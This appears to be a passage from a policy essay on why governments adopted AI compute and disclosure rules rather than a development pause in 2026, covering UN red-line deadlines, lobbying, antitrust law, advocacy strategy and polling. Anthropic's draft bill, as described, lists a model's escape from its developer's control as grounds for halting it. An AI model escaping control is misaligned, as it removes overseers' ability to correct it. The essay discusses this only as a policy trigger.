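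Drafters could reduce both risks by ending a pause in stages instead of on a single date. For example, when a five-year term ran out, the cap on compute could rise tenfold instead of disappearing, then rise again two years later unless member governments agreed to hold it. Development would then resume gradually even if those governments were deadlocked.

### The red-lines deadline

A time limit can also be a deadline for governments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched at the UN General Assembly, asked them to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of security, as has the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The campaign gives examples of possible bans, such as one on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but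 leaves the list to scientists and diplomats.

By early December 2026 governments did not appear to have made any such agreement, and with a few weeks left they were almost certain to miss the deadline. In September, however, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could bring governments together when AI passed defined capability thresholds. Their statement is not binding, and *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

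The American government is the clearest obstacle. It opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council on 23 September, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). It also declined to join a G7 group that would have tested advanced models and shared information about incidents. A White House official feared unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026).

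France had more success with a voluntary text. In the Paris Call of 9 November, developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

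That day, at a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a new deadline. He urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants shared tests, independent oversight and reports of serious incidents. This is broader than the red lines but less strict, since such a framework need not forbid anything. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

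Governments lose very little by missing either deadline. Companies may start training again when a halt reaches its end date, whether or not anyone is ready. If a deadline for an agreement passes, everyone carries on as before, which suits the governments that did not want the agreement. A pause that lasted until governments signed would give them a reason to hurry, but they would have to agree to the pause first. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to the Barbados appeal. It also mentions the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples of a red line. Shortly before the summit, negotiators extended those talks to 2028.

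## Why compute and disclosure rules came first

The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, more than five months before a 2023 letter made the first prominent call for a pause. Compute rules therefore had a head start, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same letter also asked for closer oversight, and governments have since adopted parts of that request and not the pause. Some people think governments used the powers they already had. Others blame company money, antitrust law, the strategy of people worried about AI, or a public that cared more about other things. Each explanation accounts for part of the difference, but none fits all the facts.

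### Powers that governments already had

The Biden administration could use existing law to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department had licensed exports of sensitive goods for decades, so officials could add certain chips to its lists of controlled goods, and exporters already knew how to apply for licences. The administration based the reporting rule in its October 2023 executive order on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which already existed.

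These rules placed little burden on American developers at first. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports only on training runs larger than any known at the time, so no developer had to stop work when he signed it. Officials could also correct mistakes as they went, and they revised the chip controls a year after introducing them.

A broad pause is harder to introduce in small steps, because officials must know from the first day exactly what has to stop and have the power to stop it. Supporters had not settled what should stop. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in the 2023 debate could not agree on what they meant by "pause", so a legislator who asked supporters for a draft bill would have received several incompatible ones. David Manheim was surprised to find that many opponents were objecting to something supporters had not suggested. A duty to publish a safety plan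 is much easier to draft, and by the time California required one, the largest developers were already writing them.

This explains the order in which governments acted better than it explains why they went no further, because governments that want to stop something can often find or create a way to do it. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without waiting for a new law, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a temporary pause almost as easily. The European Union created new powers, including one to bar a model from its market, but its legislators chose not to limit training.

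### Company money and investment

AI companies have reason to prefer disclosure rules to a pause, because they can keep training after publishing a safety report, while a pause would interrupt the work their value depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

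Many other companies depend on the same growth. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to nearly $6 trillion. Politicians may fear a crash in these companies' value even if no lobbyist mentions it. Trump gave a similar reason when he refused to accept rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

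The companies have also spent more on lobbying. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to federal filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined total at $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Its total is higher than the sum of these figures because the companies use different accounting methods. Meta spent more than any of the three in the same quarter, $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

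These filings contain little information about pauses. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company can list a subject without revealing which side it took, and that spending does not prove influence. Anthropic listed chip export controls, for example, and OpenAI listed antitrust protection for companies that share information. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has lobbied for some rules.

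Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. So part of the industry was opposing disclosure rules as well as stricter measures.

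California offers the best evidence that company opposition affects which rules pass. In 2024 its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also uses a size threshold but mainly requires developers to publish and report safety information. Anthropic endorsed it. Both bills had the same author and went to the same governor, and the one that let companies continue developing and releasing models became law. But SB 53 was also simpler to administer, so the comparison cannot separate company influence from the appeal of small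 steps.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it privately gave to members of Congress in 2026, shows what kind of stopping power a relatively cautious company will accept. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a text that borrows from California's laws. The largest developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if all of these conditions held:

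- The model threatened serious harm that people could foresee in the near future, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
- The risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to halt it.

The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending the model. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Critics quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* want stronger controls, and the article notes that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic answered that these were sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. Amodei's essay at the end of November added a waiting period, which Baker Botts does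 not mention as part of the draft.

Company influence cannot explain everything, however. OpenAI reported only about $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023, the year Congress first heard and ignored the call for a pause. The government imposed chip controls even though they cost Nvidia sales in China. In September 2026, the leading companies asked for help with a joint slowdown, and the administration refused.

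### The law against agreements between competitors

Amodei asked for the government's help partly because a joint slowdown might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that judges treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For other agreements, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

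If three AI companies agreed to test one another's models for dangerous abilities, a judge would probably weigh the benefits. But the judge might see an agreement not to train larger models for six months as a plain agreement to limit output. The law firm contrasts a promise that "we will collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable.

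A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. European officials have also been strict, fining carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, according to Clubic.

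Lawyers disagree about how far such cases apply to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition. In his view, the law protects a restriction necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He said they could have announced common safety protocols and let slower releases follow.

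On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argued that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination, although the letter asked the government to act. A few approving posts on social media are weak evidence of an agreement, and the suit may fail. Still, company lawyers will have noticed how quickly their chief executives' words were used in a complaint.

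Antitrust officials did not want to grant an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the companies wanted protection from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

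Other officials saw no need for an exemption because they thought companies could already cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes two of them: Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Stanley Woodward, who was leading it in September. Woodward offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern and mentioned a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That statement covers warnings about a dangerous flaw much better than it covers an agreement about when to train the next model.

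Most experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but would welcome official guidance. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central. New guidance would not remove the legal risk, because private citizens could still sue.

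Some members of Congress were more willing to help. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

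Antitrust law is a good explanation for why rival companies have not signed a pause agreement, but not for why governments have not ordered one, since companies that obeyed an act of Congress would not be conspiring. Companies may also lobby together for such an act, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint requests for legislation. The law does not stop them from talking about safety either. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

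### Why people worried about AI seldom asked for a pause

For years, the people most worried about AI hardly discussed slowing it down. Katja Grace of AI Impacts described this in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She was struck that her colleagues were willing to attempt something as ambitious as building a safe superintelligence but dismissed a slowdown as unrealistic because it would require coordinating many people.

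Many people worried about AI risk were reluctant to push for a pause because they thought that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would carry on. They also needed the cooperation of AI researchers and did not want to make enemies of them, and many liked technology and disliked opposing it. Grace thought people had accepted these arguments too easily. She pointed out that societies had often held back from valuable technologies, and that there were many ways to slow AI without a global treaty. The same reluctance seems to have influenced the 2023 letter, which was meant to make people feel safe discussing a pause.

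Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on AI risk, mostly chose to work with companies and officials. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and gained a board seat, and it said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a research centre at Georgetown University, whose researchers studied the supply of chips and recommended controls on chip-making equipment. Some of the detailed work on compute rules was therefore ready when officials became interested in AI, while detailed proposals for a treaty to halt development came later.

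Holden Karnofsky, who directed the foundation's work on AI, wrote in an October 2023 post called *We're Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." But he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, and he thought if-then commitments might be a good compromise. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, so critics may doubt his independence. His argument is still reasonable. A small group with little political influence may achieve more by asking for a rule it can get, particularly if that rule also gives officials the information and staff they would need for a pause.

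Holly Elmore, who organised protests against AI companies, disagreed. According to Astral Codex Ten, she argued that most people already disliked AI and that activists should appeal directly to the public. Many people working on AI risk came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They had long experience dealing with companies and regulators, and had much less confidence in protests and advertising.

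The advocates who thought in 2023 that a pause was politically out of reach were right for at least the next three years. But their caution probably helped keep it out of reach, because few people prepared a workable version. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the time well, and his argument may also have dissuaded people who would otherwise have supported one.

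But this explanation overstates the influence of a small community. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, and it made governments around the world aware of its request for a pause. Those governments could have taken up the request regardless of Open Philanthropy's views. The strategy of safety organisations helps explain why there was no good draft of a pause law, but legislators often write laws without a foundation-funded draft.

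### What the public wanted, and how much it cared

Americans appear to have favoured some kind of pause from the beginning. YouGov polled them about one a few days after the 2023 letter, and Rethink Priorities, a research group, did so again that spring. The Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the result, commissioned a poll in 2025. Krueger cites several polls from the autumn of 2026.

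| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | More than 20,000 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | A pause on certain AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% chose one or the other |
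| Poll cited by Krueger, October 2026 | Americans; size not given | American companies pause alone until Congress acts | A majority in favour, including 70% of Democrats |

The poll questions are worded too differently for the table to show a trend. The two polls from 2023 were taken within weeks of each other but differ by 18 points, which suggests that many people had no firm opinion. The 2026 result may be the most impressive because, as Krueger describes it, the proposal would have American companies stop while Chinese ones continued. But he doesn't give the exact question or the sample size. Finke notes that there is little data from outside the United States and Britain.

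People can favour a pause without caring much about it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, far more people named nuclear war than AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In the years before 2026, very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. A legislator who voted for a pause in 2023 would have greatly angered some companies in return for mild approval from many people.

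Judging by the exit poll on "AI and data centers", that had changed by November 2026, although voters who called the issue a major factor did not necessarily consider it the most important one. A cautious politician could still interpret the election as a demand for cheaper electricity.

Public opinion also does little to explain why disclosure rules did better than a pause, because both were popular. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73 percent of people wanted strong regulation of advanced AI, but few of them can have had firm views about safety frameworks or incident reports. Low public interest probably helped disclosure rules, since companies and officials could settle the details without much outside pressure.

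### What changed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, some of these obstacles became much smaller while others hardly changed, which allows a rough test of the explanations. The attack on Hugging Face made the danger more believable. The Indian Express reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, partly because, he said, those developing AI sincerely think "it could kill us all" before 2030. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream. Amodei's essay followed within days, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support.

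| Possible obstacle | Change between July and early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fear of looking foolish | Much smaller: leading companies' executives and employees called for slowing |
| Little public concern | Smaller: many voters called AI a major factor in their vote |
| Company opposition | Smaller for pacing, but the companies still opposed a long halt |
| Antitrust law | Little change: no exemption appears to have passed, and subscribers sued |
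| No agreed definition or legal power | Some progress: members of Congress drafted bills, but passed none |
| Verification and the race with China | Almost no change, apart from talks between the two governments |
| The president's opposition | No change |

Pausing and slowing AI became central to public debate even though a pause had become hardly any easier to carry out, so practical difficulties alone cannot explain the earlier silence. People needed visible evidence of danger, and they needed someone with a reputation in AI to say that slowing down was reasonable. This episode cannot show which of the two mattered more, because the incidents, the faster progress and the endorsements all came within about ten weeks. The order of events slightly favors the incidents, since Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of the reasons for his endorsement.

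The Sanders–Casar bill's failure to pass by December reflects the slow pace of Congress more than anything specific to pauses. Five months is a short time for legislation. The EU took more than three years to turn its first proposal for the AI Act into law, and Congress also passed no disclosure law for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026.

The steps that officials and legislators took quickly are better evidence. The White House arranged voluntary audits. Senators worked on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic proposed a bill with a high threshold for halting any model. All three deal with one company or one model at a time and let the rest of the industry continue. This is what one would expect if investment, the race with China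 and the convenience of familiar rules were still limiting what politicians would consider.

Trump's opposition is also a simpler explanation for the lack of a pause law in the United States in late 2026. He called the idea that AI would take over a "Hoax" in a post quoted by Truthout, and a bill needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. His opposition does not explain why the Biden administration asked for reports instead of a halt, or why European legislators made the same choice.

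The Congress that meets in January 2027 could help distinguish between these explanations. Trump has resisted both a slowdown and most new regulation. If a Democratic majority sends him a disclosure bill but never brings a pause to a vote, his opposition alone will not explain why Congress treated the two differently.
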